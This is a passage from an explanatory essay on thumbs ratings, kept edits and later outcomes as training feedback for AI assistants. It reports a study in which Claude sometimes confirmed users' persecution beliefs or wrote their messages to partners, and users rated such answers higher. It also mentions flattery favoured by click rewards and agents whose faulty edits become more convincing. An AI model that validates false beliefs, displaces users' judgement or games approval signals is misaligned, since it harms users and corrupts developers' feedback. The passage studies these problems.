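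Users may also approve of an assistant that does their thinking for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether harm followed.

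Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. In some cases Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, people asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's text word for word and came back for the next message.

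The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. When the transcript suggested that the distortion had actually happened, the share was below average if people seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but still above average if they seemed to have come to believe something false.

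This reversal is partly due to how the researchers identified the cases. Someone who tells Claude "you made me do stupid things" counts as having acted against their values, and is also likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who writes "you've opened my eyes" counts as having adopted a false belief, and is likely to press thumbs-up. The result still shows a serious weakness in thumbs ratings. If a chatbot persuades a man that his neighbours are spying on him, his thumbs-up reflects the chatbot's opinion as much as his own. This is close to echoed feedback, except that he never meant to let the chatbot judge for him.

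The study can't show that people prefer these answers to better ones, because nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. People who ask for reassurance may give high ratings whatever answer they get. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a tendency to rate personal conversations higher than technical ones can't fully explain it. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's, which still allows a good deal of disagreement.

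The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, but one explanation they offer is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, and emotional conversations become a larger part of the feedback. If so, a developer who kept the same button and training method could still be training the model on a different set of conversations.

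Higher ratings for disempowering answers need not lead to a model that gives more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out such answers and sampled 32 answers to each. They selected the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect. But if a reward is neutral about disempowering answers, adding a click signal that favours them, as OpenAI apparently did with flattery, would make the total reward favour them too.

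Outside researchers can't easily check results like these, because the conversations are private. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of how people use Claude.

### Clicks, kept work and later outcomes

OpenAI's thumbs, Cursor's kept edits and the regrets in Claude's transcripts capture people's reactions at different times.

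| Signal | Effort for the user | Delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | One press, by those who choose to | Seconds | Later regret, and everyone who doesn't click |
| Kept work | None beyond normal use | Usually under an hour at Cursor | Whether anyone read the work, and tasks the agent avoided |
| Later outcome | None if software records it, otherwise a follow-up | Days to months | Better options nobody tried, and other causes of the result |

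The work users keep has a large advantage over clicks as feedback. A programmer who keeps a bad edit has to deal with the consequences, while a mistaken thumbs-up has none for the person who gave it. Kept work also covers nearly everyone who uses the product, not just those who rate answers. But unlike a click, keeping work doesn't require the user to react to the answer.

Of the three, outcomes are the hardest to influence with flattery or confident explanations. Hindsight feedback greatly improved the simulated shopping chatbot's recommendations, but its customers learned the truth about a television almost at once, whereas a fault in a large program may take a month to appear. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, feedback on that fault would concern a version 144 releases old, and Jackson and colleagues want their training data to come from the current version or one very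 close to it. They expect agents to work on longer tasks and receive feedback less often but on complete results. Such feedback would help only if the user can judge the result when it arrives.

A company could still check its fast signals against slow outcomes by following a random sample of kept edits for a month and counting how many turn out to be faulty. In the invented example, 100 of the 900 edits kept before the extra training were faulty, or 11%. If the agent had improved, the share afterwards would be 80 out of 920, about 9%. If its faulty edits had only become more convincing, the share would be 120 out of 920, or 13%.
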